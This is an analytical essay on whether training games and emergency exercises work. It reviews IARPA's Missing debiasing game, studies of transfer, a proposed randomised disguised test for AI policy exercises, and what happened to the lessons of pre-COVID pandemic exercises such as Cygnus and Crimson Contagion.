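The programme came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *Sirius*, the goal was to create serious games that train people to recognise and reduce six cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, that commonly affect intelligence analysis.

| Bias | What people do |
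|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Look for evidence that supports what they already believe |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation |
| Bias blind spot | Notice bias in others but not in themselves |
| Anchoring | Give too much weight to one piece of information, often the first |
| Representativeness | Judge how likely something is by how typical it looks |
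| Projection | Assume that other people think and feel as they do |

Confirmation bias can have grave consequences. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that some American analysts had been so sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that they disregarded evidence to the contrary.

Bush's *SIRIUS Overview* describes a 50-month programme that began in October 2011 and covered the first three biases in one phase and the other three in the next. Several teams built games, and IARPA kept only the best performers after each round of tests. A team led by the contractor Leidos was one of two that remained at the end. It made *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, about the first three biases, and a sequel about the others.

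In *Missing*, the player searches New York for a neighbour who has disappeared. As Symborski, Barton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Design and Development of Serious Games Using Iterative Evaluation*, each of its three episodes has the same structure:

1. *Play*: the player makes decisions in scenes that tend to bring out the biases. The first episode starts this way, before any teaching, so that players make the errors themselves.
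2. *Teach*: experts on screen define the biases and explain how to avoid them, and the player learns how biased each decision was.
3. *Test*: the player solves practice problems on confirmation bias, with immediate feedback.

In one type of problem, a baker has used margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients. The cake has turned out well, and the baker thinks the honey is responsible. The better test is to go back to sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour, though it is tempting to bake another cake with honey. If the cake is just as good with sugar, the honey wasn't the reason.

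The first version of the game, which had no practice problems, cut players' scores for the attribution error by 55 per cent and for the blind spot by 45 per cent, but for confirmation bias by only 2 per cent. The designers then added practice problems and four more scenes about confirmation bias, and the final version cut that score by 28.5 per cent. They also changed other things, such as the controls, but the extra teaching is the most likely explanation for the improvement.

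People who tested the sequel objected when the feedback told them they were biased, and became less receptive to what followed. The designers reworded the feedback to say that bias might have affected the answer. A facilitator who has to correct a minister may need similar wording.

IARPA wanted the first game to reduce players' bias by 50 per cent immediately and keep it 35 per cent lower after eight weeks. The final version achieved reductions of 46 and 35 per cent. The sequel fell far short of its targets, reducing bias by 41 per cent immediately against a target of 75 per cent, and by 29 per cent after twelve weeks against a target of 65 per cent.

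IARPA also barred the teams from leading discussions with players after the game, because it wanted to test the games alone (IARPA, *Office of Incisive Analysis, Sirius Program*, 2011). *Missing* therefore gives players automated feedback instead of the debrief used in AI tabletop exercises.

### Game against video

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared the two games with videos about the same biases. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play a game once, for about an hour, or to watch a video for half an hour. In the two experiments, 243 and 238 people completed the laboratory session, about two-thirds of them in the game groups. Participants answered questions that measured their biases before the training, immediately afterwards, and online eight or twelve weeks later. The table shows how far their bias scores fell.

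| Experiment | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three biases, later test at 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Other three biases, later test at 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

The game was clearly better in the first experiment. Its advantage in the second was small, and by twelve weeks it was no longer statistically significant.

The first game's standardised effect was 1.68 immediately after training and 1.11 eight weeks later, compared with 0.69 and 0.66 for the video. For confirmation bias alone, the game's effect fell from 1.09 to 0.58 and the video's from 0.38 to 0.26. These effects are much larger than World Climate's, but the questions measured the same skill that the training had just taught.

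The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test more than once. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later comparison of five games, including *Missing*, with an unrelated video. People who watched that video also became less biased over the following eight weeks, but less so than the players. At eight weeks, four of the five games had reduced bias more than a video about the biases. In a second experiment, none of the three best games had done so at twelve weeks, so a game's advantage over a video may not last.

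The video taught people to recognise the biases better than the game did. In the first experiment, its viewers scored 69 out of 100 on recognising and telling apart the biases immediately after training, while the players scored 59. Yet the players' own judgements were less biased. An evaluator who relied on a quiz about definitions would therefore have chosen the wrong method. An evaluator of an AI exercise could make the same mistake by only asking players to explain what they have learned.

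Morewedge and colleagues also tested six kinds of confirmation bias, three of which the game taught. Two months later, players still did better than before the game on the three kinds it hadn't taught (an effect size of 0.65), and this gain had lasted at least as well as the gain on the kinds it had taught. This is good evidence that players learned more than the answers to particular puzzles. But the researchers testing them were the same ones who had trained them, so they had good reason to remember the lesson.

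### A racing problem with no warning

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that reminder. They offered *Missing* to 318 graduate students at HEC Paris, a French business school, as free training in managerial decision-making. All but two signed up, each choosing a session within a 20-day period. The students also had to work on a business case in one of their ordinary courses. The case wasn't on the syllabus, a different teacher ran the class, and nobody mentioned any connection with the game. Some students worked on the case before playing the game and others after.

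In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team whose engines sometimes fail, and must decide whether to race on a cold day. Pulling out is expensive, and the story makes racing look like the better choice. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no obvious pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after a cold-weather launch in 1986.

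The researchers excluded 26 students who might have known the case, which left 182 who had already played the game and 108 who hadn't. Of the untrained students, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the trained ones. If the game caused the difference, it led about one trained student in seven to a better decision. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 24 percentage points, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

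*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to make the worse choice. The journal's current abstract gives 19 per cent, which matches the data (13.4 ÷ 72.2). This corrected figure is a relative reduction, and the difference between the groups was 13 percentage points. Korteling and colleagues misread it as meaning that the lesson transferred for about 19 per cent of the students.

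This result is equivalent to a standardised effect of about 0.33 under a common conversion. That is smaller than the 0.58 for confirmation bias two months after the laboratory game, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Most of the trained students still chose to race.

The students had to apply a lesson from a story about corporate fraud to a problem about motor racing. The training took place in a computer room and the test in a classroom, often weeks later and without a prompt to use the lesson. The two tasks were far apart on several of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions. But both took place at the same school, and a wrong answer had no real consequences. The researchers also didn't study the students' decisions in their later jobs.

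### Was it the game?

Students picked their own sessions, so the better decision-makers may have signed up for the early ones. The trained group scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people question their first answer, though the game may have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained when they adjusted for these scores, grades, work experience and other differences. It also appeared among the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case, and who were probably more alike. In that group, 48 per cent of the trained students chose to race, compared with 73 per cent of the untrained students. These checks are sensible, but random assignment would have been more convincing, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

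Caution is another possible explanation. The right answer was to withdraw, so a game that only made people more nervous would have produced the same result as one that improved their reasoning. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, although the researchers found that confidence didn't account for the effect. They also wrote down fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not detectably more against it, as we would expect under either explanation. Testing students on a second case, in which the data show that a worrying engine is safe, would help to distinguish between the two.

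The evidence that the effect lasts is also weaker than it looks. Among the 57 students who had played at least 43 days before the case, 63.2 per cent raced, which isn't significantly different from either the 56.8 per cent of more recent players or the 72.2 per cent of untrained students who did.

Nobody appears to have repeated the disguised test. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, an account for general readers, describes the findings as "limited to a single field experiment". Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that followed people for at least two weeks after bias training or tested transfer to realistic new situations. They found twelve suitable articles, and only the one reporting the disguised test met their standard for transfer. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions.

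They also suspect that players learn a "trick", looking for evidence against any hypothesis they test, and remain just as biased in other ways. That may be true, but the trick would still be worth teaching if people use it unprompted on an unfamiliar problem. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, it would have helped a committee that suspected China to ask what it would expect to see if China were innocent.

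A more recent study trained people whose jobs resemble those of the officials in AI exercises. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested experts who had contributed to a European government's assessment of risks such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. The training was a 15-minute lecture followed by the racing case as a group exercise. Confirmation bias fell among both the 56 analysts and the 116 master's students who completed the study, though the analysts had shown less of it before the training. This suggests that experts can benefit too, but the study adds little evidence about transfer because everyone answered similar questions immediately after the training and there was no untrained group.

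### Other games and other training

The laboratory effects of *Missing* are unusually large. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect across the 41 studies that could be combined was 0.26, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. One reason the effects of *Missing* are larger is that its laboratory figures compared players with their own earlier scores, while these trials compared trained people with a control group. The average may also be too high, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods.

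Longer teaching may achieve more. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, report that a semester-long course reduced four biases, with effects above 0.80 lasting up to 16 months. The comparison group took philosophy classes without the training. A fifth bias, the gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads), didn't improve.

The standard reference on simulation games in general is still Sitzmann's (2011) *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games*, which covers 65 comparisons and 6,476 trainees.

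| Outcome | Reported advantage of the game group | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability | 20% | 0.52 |
| Skills | 14% | 0.37 |
| Factual knowledge | 11% | 0.28 |
| Retention | 9% | 0.22 |

Sitzmann found that confidence rose more than knowledge or skill did, so officials who leave an exercise saying they feel prepared may be less prepared than they feel. Games also did worse than other active teaching, so a seminar in which officials argue over a case could teach more than a game.

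In medicine, researchers have measured how training affects patients. *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (2011), a review of more than 600 studies, found average effect sizes of about 1.2 for knowledge, 0.8 for behaviour with patients and 0.5 for patient outcomes, compared with no training.

The effect shrank at each step away from the classroom, even though a simulated operation is much closer to a real one than an AGI scenario is to anything officials have faced so far.

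Attempts to improve thinking in general have mostly failed. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on working-memory training and found no convincing evidence that it improves reasoning or school skills when the comparison group also does some activity. In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses of cognitive training and estimated that far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those practised, was about zero after allowing for placebo effects and publication bias.

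Memory training is meant to strengthen a general capacity, whereas *Missing* teaches a specific rule and when to use it. An AI exercise that teaches officials to check a developer's claims independently is closer to *Missing*, and has a better chance of working than one meant to make them better at handling crises, which is closer to memory training.

### What helps a lesson carry over

Varied practice seems to help, especially when people are free to make mistakes. In error-management training, trainees explore a task with little guidance, and the trainer encourages them to treat errors as useful. Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies of this method in 2008 and found an average effect size of 0.44. The effect was 0.80 on new tasks that called for a different solution, but only 0.20 on tasks much like the training. Crisis exercises suit this method because a wrong decision in an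 exercise harms nobody.

According to the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), the 2025 meta-analysis found that training on a range of biases helped most. Three of the four studies of repeated play that Korteling and colleagues discuss found that playing a game twice reduced bias more than playing it once, but most officials play an AI exercise only once.

People also need to know the principle. A 2005 analysis by Paul Taylor, Darlene Russ-Eft and Daniel Chan covered 117 studies of training in which people watch a skill being demonstrated, such as handling a complaint, and then practise it. It found that skills improved most when trainers stated the main points as rules. Transfer was greatest when trainees saw bad examples as well as good ones and practised on situations they had thought of themselves.

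Comparing cases can bring out a principle they share. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) taught people to spot the same error in different situations. Four weeks later, 58 per cent of those who had learned about statistical errors this way said the training had changed a decision they made, compared with 32 per cent of those who had learned definitions and strategies. Both figures are self-reported. RAND could try the method by having the same officials play through a cyber attack and a pandemic, then asking them what the two crises had in common.

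Some of the strongest evidence is for debriefs. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur combined 61 studies in 2021 and found an average effect of 0.79, above the 0.67 that Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli reported in 2013. Many of these studies measured performance on a similar task soon afterwards, so the figures are better evidence of near transfer than of far transfer. Still, an organiser who is short of time should probably cut a turn of the game rather than the debrief.

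Extra realism may be a poor use of money. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026) report in *AI-Enabled Serious Games* that more realistic simulations don't reliably improve learning and sometimes distract people from it. This doesn't contradict Armstrong's argument that realism makes role-play better at forecasting, because a game can predict decisions well without teaching well. A designer who wants to teach could spend less on imitation news broadcasts and more on practice and feedback.

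Whether people use what they learned in a session depends a lot on their workplace. Brian Blume and colleagues reviewed 89 studies in 2010 and found that people used their training more where colleagues and managers supported it. Support mattered more for open-ended skills such as leadership than for fixed procedures such as using a computer program, and crisis judgement is open-ended. Taylor and colleagues found that trainees used their training more when their superiors had also taken it. An official who learns to question a company's safety claims will do so more readily if the head of the department has played the same exercise.

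### A disguised test for an AI exercise

An AI exercise could have a stronger version of the HEC Paris test. The organisers would randomly divide volunteers into officials who play now and a waiting list who play later, and give everyone the same disguised decision before the waiting list plays. The number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the standardised effect the organisers want to be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For an effect of 0.3, *n* is about 175.

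That sample is large enough only if every official learns independently. People who play together don't, because they share a facilitator and a story and hear the same outspoken players. The intraclass correlation measures how alike their later answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from people in different sessions) to 1 (identical). With *m* players in a session and a correlation of *r*, the organisers must multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For sessions of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1.

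| | Effect of 0.3 | Effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People per group, if all learn independently | 175 | 63 |
| People per group, in sessions of 12 | 367 | 132 |
| Sessions per group | 31 | 11 |
| Sessions per group, if a fifth of people miss the later test | 34 | 13 |

The last row is realistic, since about a fifth of the people in the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues didn't complete the online test. It is also wiser to plan for an effect of 0.3 than 0.5, since the effect was 0.33 at HEC Paris and averaged 0.26 across bias training.

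Two groups of 31 sessions make 62 in total. That is feasible for RAND, which has run hundreds of sessions, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising would need more than five years at their past pace.

The later decision should test a lesson with a right answer, such as checking a company's account of its own system against independent evidence. Two months after the exercise, a different part of the government could send each official a file about railway signals as part of a routine course. In it, the supplier says recent faults are harmless and asks to keep the system running. One annex lists the faults by date, and another, in a different format, lists software updates and days without faults. An official who compares the two annexes will see that the faults began with an update and are getting worse.

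Half of the officials in each group should receive a version in which the annexes show that the supplier is right. Players who have only become more suspicious will do better when the supplier is wrong and worse when it is right, while players who have learned to check will do better on both versions. Judges who don't know who has played could grade the written advice on a scale, which gives more information than a yes or no. With a yes-or-no grade, detecting a difference as large as the one at HEC Paris would take about 193 people per group, before adjusting for sessions.

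Sellier and colleagues told their students about the test only after everyone had finished. Officials could agree at sign-up to let researchers use some of their later coursework, without learning which pieces. The organisers should also assign whole offices either to play or to join the waiting list, so that players don't pass the lesson to colleagues who are still waiting.

If the comparison group attended a talk or a seminar instead of waiting, the difference would probably be smaller. If it were 0.15 instead of 0.3, each group would need four times as many people, or about 122 sessions' worth. It would be sensible to run the smaller trial, with the waiting list, first, because an exercise that does no better than waiting is unlikely to do better than a good seminar.

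## Pandemic exercises before COVID-19: what institutions did with the lessons

A disguised test can show whether an official has learned to check a supplier's claims, but not whether the official's department will change its practices as a result. Pandemic planning offers evidence on the second question, because three governments rehearsed a pandemic shortly before COVID-19. A British exercise exposed serious weaknesses three years before the pandemic. An American exercise ended five months before the first US case. South Korean specialists rehearsed an outbreak of unknown pneumonia from China two weeks before China disclosed a real one.

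### Exercise Cygnus

More than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus on 18–20 October 2016. Most worked from their usual offices and contacted each other by phone and email, as they would in a real crisis. They prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the committee through which British ministers manage emergencies. Staff posing as journalists rang press officers and wrote stories based on the answers.

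The scenario started in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. According to the official report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The report has 22 detailed lessons, which support four main findings:

- Nobody had an overview of how all the organisations would work together, and some plans relied on bodies that no longer existed.
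- The government should consider emergency laws to relax rules that would slow the response.
- Planners didn't understand how the public would react to a severe pandemic.
- Local services would run out of capacity, especially in hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead.

Cygnus gave only partial warning of the disaster in care homes, though people often say it predicted it. The warning was about capacity, because local officials doubted that social care could support the patients the health service planned to move there to free hospital beds. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes before routine testing of such patients began, and the great danger then was that they would carry the virus with them.

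Ninety-three per cent of participants agreed that the exercise had raised important issues and lessons, and the rest didn't answer the question. But the evaluation had weaknesses. Each organisation appointed its own evaluator, and the list of evaluations received includes none from the Treasury or the education and transport departments.

### What Britain had finished by 2020

In October 2020, the government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each of them, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). But an internal progress table from that June, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later released, lists eight lessons as fully dealt with, six as partly dealt with, and eight as still in progress. The two accounts can both be true if "acted on" includes work that had started but not finished.

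Even the finished lessons had sometimes changed little. Some asked only for further work, which officials could complete without making anyone safer. Lesson 5, on deciding which patients to treat when hospitals can't treat everyone, begins "Further work is required to inform consideration of the issues". Lesson 6 asked for further work on how hospitals would expand their capacity. Officials marked both as complete after writing two internal briefing papers. The health service was still drafting the guidance that hospitals would use, and planned to publish it when a pandemic came.

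Cygnus did lead officials across the four UK governments to draft a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. Parliament passed the Act within a week of its introduction in March 2020. As with CISA's playbook, outsiders can trace how institutions used the exercise, and in this case a real emergency followed. Cygnus was only partly responsible, because the health department had already studied which rules it would need to relax. England's first lockdown also rested on a public health law from 1984, not on the Act.

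The draft bill included a power to close schools, but in June 2020, three months after schools had closed to most children, the education department still had not finished its work on how closures would affect society.

Hallett (2024), the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found in its first report, *Module 1 report*, that British governments and civil services had "failed their citizens" and that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She concluded that Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had properly implemented the lessons of past exercises.

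That conclusion is plausible for the exercises as a whole but less so for Cygnus alone. Its 22 lessons included no recommendation for mass testing or contact tracing, so a government that had acted on all of them would still have had to build both from scratch. It might have had better plans for care homes and a clearer division of responsibilities.

### Why the lessons got lost

Some lessons were never assigned to anyone. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. The participants agreed on twelve actions, including a briefing paper on how South Korea had handled MERS and a comparison of enforced quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign the actions but never did, and it completed neither the briefing paper nor the planning for quarantine.

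In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work arising from Cygnus. A month earlier, a committee of ministers had agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. All three would have been valuable in 2020, but the board's work plan left them out. The ministers' committee never met again, so it could not question the omission. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand".

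Competing priorities then stopped much of the work. From late 2018, officials moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, and the board didn't meet for a year. The programme was already late by then, so Yellowhammer, the best-known explanation, can't account for the whole delay. The board had originally meant to finish by early 2018, and a senior official had warned in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources. Hallett concludes that it would have been late even without Yellowhammer.

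Yellowhammer also brought some benefits. Ministers told the inquiry that the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could redeploy in the pandemic. The inquiry also heard that the government had increased stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. Preparing for one emergency can help with another, though these preparations suited a pandemic by luck.

People who knew the lessons also left their posts. During Cygnus, some organisations relied on what staff remembered from the 2009 swine flu pandemic because nobody had written the procedures down. By January 2020, Britain's prime minister and health secretary had both changed since the exercise. New ministers can read a report only if someone knows that it exists and where to find it.

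Secrecy made the lessons harder to apply. Private care home providers had no chance to learn from the Cygnus report, although care homes were one of its main concerns. BreakingNews.ie (2020) reported that the public first read it after a leak to The Guardian in May 2020. The government published it that October. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, didn't learn about Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

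The choice of disease also limited what the exercises could teach. British planners expected influenza to spread too fast to stop, so Cygnus began after the chance to contain it had passed. Alice covered tracing and quarantine, but its outbreak reached only 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Nobody combined the two exercises to ask how Britain might stop a new disease that spread like Cygnus's influenza and called for the measures discussed in Alice.

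Cygnus also assumed that Britons abroad would come home only for medical care. The scenario didn't include closed borders or cancelled flights, and "repatriation" meant bringing home the dead. In 2020, the Foreign Office had to help large numbers of stranded travellers.

Still, an influenza exercise was better preparation for COVID-19 than this suggests. Both diseases fill hospitals, keep staff at home and strain care homes, and officials could have acted on those lessons without knowing which virus was coming. Britain had no plan for mass testing because the scenario was influenza, but that doesn't explain why its plans for social care were unfinished.

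### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. The last and largest took place on 13–16 August and included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home. The exercise began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

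The main findings, in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), came remarkably close to the problems of the following spring.

| Subject | Finding in 2019 | Events in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | HHS must lead the response but can't assign work to other departments | HHS led at first, but by late March the federal disaster agency, FEMA, was running operations |
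| Funding | HHS will need more than $10 billion as soon as a new strain appears | Congress's first emergency package, worth $8.3 billion, became law about six weeks after the first US case |
| Supplies | The country can't make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and imports won't fill the gap | Hospitals ran short of protective equipment, and staff reused masks meant for single use |

Officials also predicted smaller problems. States didn't know how to request supplies from the federal government, and schools that closed at different times caused confusion. Federal and state bodies struggled to move their staff to remote work.

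The exercise was less accurate about the law. HHS thought that money from FEMA's disaster fund was "likely not available" for a pandemic, because the law's definition of a major disaster doesn't mention pandemics and no president had used it for one. In March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under that law, and he later approved major disaster declarations for every state. The participants had identified a real uncertainty that they couldn't resolve through discussion. Commissioning a legal opinion the week after the exercise might have resolved it.

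HuffPost, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported in March 2020 that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. That seems fair, but the government also had little time. HHS finished the report in January 2020, the month of the first American case, and nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in the five months after the exercise. Cygnus is a better test of whether governments act on the lessons, because Britain had more than three years to do so.

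The better criticism is that much of this was already known. HHS had designed the series because of problems in its responses to swine flu, Ebola and Zika, and it wrote in its report that the exercise had "confirmed" the main gaps. Another exercise may be a poor use of money when earlier ones have already identified the problem.

Robert Kadlec, who directed the exercise, was still in charge of preparedness at HHS when the pandemic began, so staff turnover doesn't explain the American case well. He knew the findings well, but his office couldn't give orders to other departments or appropriate $10 billion for itself. Secrecy may have mattered more, since HHS restricted the report to people who needed to know, and released it in September 2020 only after a freedom of information request. Members of Congress might have been more willing to provide the money if they had read in the autumn of 2019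 how much HHS would need.

The US government eventually found ways to get supplies. A federal programme sped up deliveries of protective equipment during the pandemic, according to CIDRAP's *US program sped delivery of 1.2 billion personal protective equipment items*. Practising for a shortage may have helped officials organise this faster, but the shortage alone gave them enough reason to try it.

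### South Korea's unknown pneumonia

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean infectious disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a family returns from China with pneumonia of unknown cause and the disease spreads to their colleagues and to medical workers. One of the experts said the exercise led directly to tools the country used less than a month later (Shin, *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*, Reuters).

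A longer version carried by RNZ says the team worked out a procedure for identifying an unknown pathogen and its origin, along with testing techniques, and used them when the first suspected patient appeared on 20 January 2020. Both details come from an unpublished government document that Reuters had seen. The main evidence for the exercise's effect is therefore that document and the opinion of a participant, who had an obvious reason to think well of the exercise.

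Some of the tools also predated the exercise. South Korea's disease control agency had set up a laboratory task force on unknown diseases in 2018. The task force had sorted such diseases into five groups by symptoms, designed a diagnostic procedure for each, and begun preparing an exercise about a new coronavirus in September of that year. The December session may have improved these procedures and given staff practice with them, but it probably didn't create them.

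China disclosed the Wuhan outbreak two weeks after the session. If the Korean team would otherwise have started this work then, the session saved it two weeks at most. That could be valuable early in an epidemic, when case numbers can double in days, but nobody has shown how much time the team actually gained.

Finding the first patients was also a different task from testing hundreds of thousands of people. For mass testing, South Korea relied on changes it made after a MERS outbreak in 2015. Hallett describes how it built a network of public and private laboratories and added beds for isolating patients. It also changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they authorised the first commercial COVID-19 test in early February 2020.

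The MERS outbreak probably explains both the exercise and much of the successful response. The Japan Times (2022) calls the exercise's timing a fluke but attributes the choice of subject to what the country had learned from MERS. A government frightened by a real coronavirus is likely both to hold coronavirus exercises and to pay for laboratories, so a good response would have followed the exercises even if they had achieved nothing. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, also traced and quarantined contacts early.

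### What Britain changed for Pegasus

Hallett recommended that the UK hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to later waves. Exercise Pegasus began in September 2025. Its scenario, as described in a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025), avoids several of Cygnus's limitations.

| | Cygnus | Pegasus |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Influenza | A new enterovirus from a fictional island |
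| Starting point | Seventh week of the response | Emergence of the disease |
| Stages | Treatment and escalation | Emergence, containment and mitigation, with recovery to follow |
| Timing | Three consecutive days | Three days over six weeks, with a further phase planned for 2026 |
| Participants | More than 950 | Thousands |
| Publication | After a leak, four years later | Promised in advance |

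Starting with the emergence of the disease matters most because it makes officials decide whether to try to stop the virus before they discuss how to cope with it. The gaps between exercise days also give departments time to check a legal power or consult a supplier. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that every government department took part, as did local resilience forums, the partnerships of councils, emergency services and health bodies that plan for emergencies. Only eight of 42 forums had taken part in Cygnus.

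In March 2026 the UK government published a new pandemic strategy that draws on early findings from Pegasus and replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. HEFMA reports about £1 billion of investment in health protection alongside it. Public Health England had suggested reviewing the old strategy almost nine years earlier, in its July 2017 report on Cygnus. The COVID-19 inquiry had also pressed for a new strategy, so Pegasus probably affected the strategy's contents more than the decision to write one.

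The new strategy doesn't meet one of the main requests from participants in Cygnus in 2016, who wanted a single description of what each organisation would do in a pandemic. The UK government says the strategy isn't a response plan and doesn't set out operational roles and responsibilities.

Publication has also been slow. Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the recovery phase would take place that summer and the report would follow in the winter, according to Westminster Brief. The delay is modest if counted from the recovery phase, but the lessons about containment date from October 2025, so local planners will have waited more than a year for the full findings. Until the government publishes the report and a plan that says who is responsible for each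 action, outsiders can judge the design of Pegasus but not most of its results.

### What studies of emergency exercises measure

Pandemic exercises are only a small part of emergency training, so research on health emergency exercises in general should also be useful. A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants in these exercises generally reported knowing their plans better and feeling more confident. Most of this evidence was self-reported soon after the exercise.

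A later rapid review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, re-examined 86 studies from Skryabina's review along with 353 newer search results. Only 15 met its criteria, partly because it focused narrowly on public health agencies. The included studies also show how weak the usual methods are. One covers 31 tabletop exercises that RAND researchers ran with American health departments. Its lessons come from participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and after-action reports, and from the researchers' own reflections.

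Another search, described in *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises*, began with 123 relevant articles and found only ten that reported an evaluation of a health exercise. This shortage is surprising given American spending on health security, which *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* put at well over $20 billion since 2002. That paper found many anecdotes about better responses but little systematic data. Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to compare many responses.

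Recent evaluations still rely on participants' opinions. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes exercises in Cook Islands, Costa Rica, Lebanon and Mongolia. In Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were better prepared for a future emergency. They may be right, but Cygnus received similarly high ratings, and Britain then did not finish acting on most of its lessons.

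After the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, which killed 22 people, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded. Those who had taken part in exercises beforehand reported feeling better prepared. This is more informative than a form handed out at the end of an exercise, because the workers had since faced a real emergency. But their feeling better prepared doesn't show that they treated patients faster or better. Staff who join exercises may also be more experienced or more interested in emergencies, and people who have lived through an attack may remember their training differently.

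The public inquiry into the bombing found that the police officer responsible for coordinating the early response was overwhelmed, a risk that earlier exercises had revealed and the force hadn't addressed. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. Exercises may well have helped individual nurses and doctors, as the bias training at HEC Paris seems to have helped individual students, but the organisations around them still repeated a known mistake.

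### A fairer comparison

The experiences of Britain and South Korea don't establish whether exercises work. Britain might have done even worse without Cygnus, since it would have had no draft bill ready, and a correct warning isn't worthless just because a government ignores it. South Korea might have done just as well without its December session. Reporters also had more reason to look for a successful exercise in a country that had contained the virus than in one that hadn't.

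A better approach is to compare the lessons a government completed with those it didn't. According to the British government, officials had completed the follow-up work on staff absence with water companies, and the companies suffered no significant disruption from COVID-19. Work to expand social care had stopped halfway, and social care struggled. But the findings from Cygnus show that water companies already had well-developed plans before the follow-up work. Officials tend to finish the easy tasks first, so the completed areas would probably have done better anyway.

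Local areas offer a cleaner comparison. Researchers could check whether the eight forums that played in Cygnus delivered protective equipment to care homes sooner in 2020 than the other 34. With groups this small, and the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, the difference would have to be about

2.8 × √(1/8 + 1/34) ≈ 1.1

standard deviations, which is very large. The eight were not a random sample either, and six of them had already exercised their pandemic plans since 2014.

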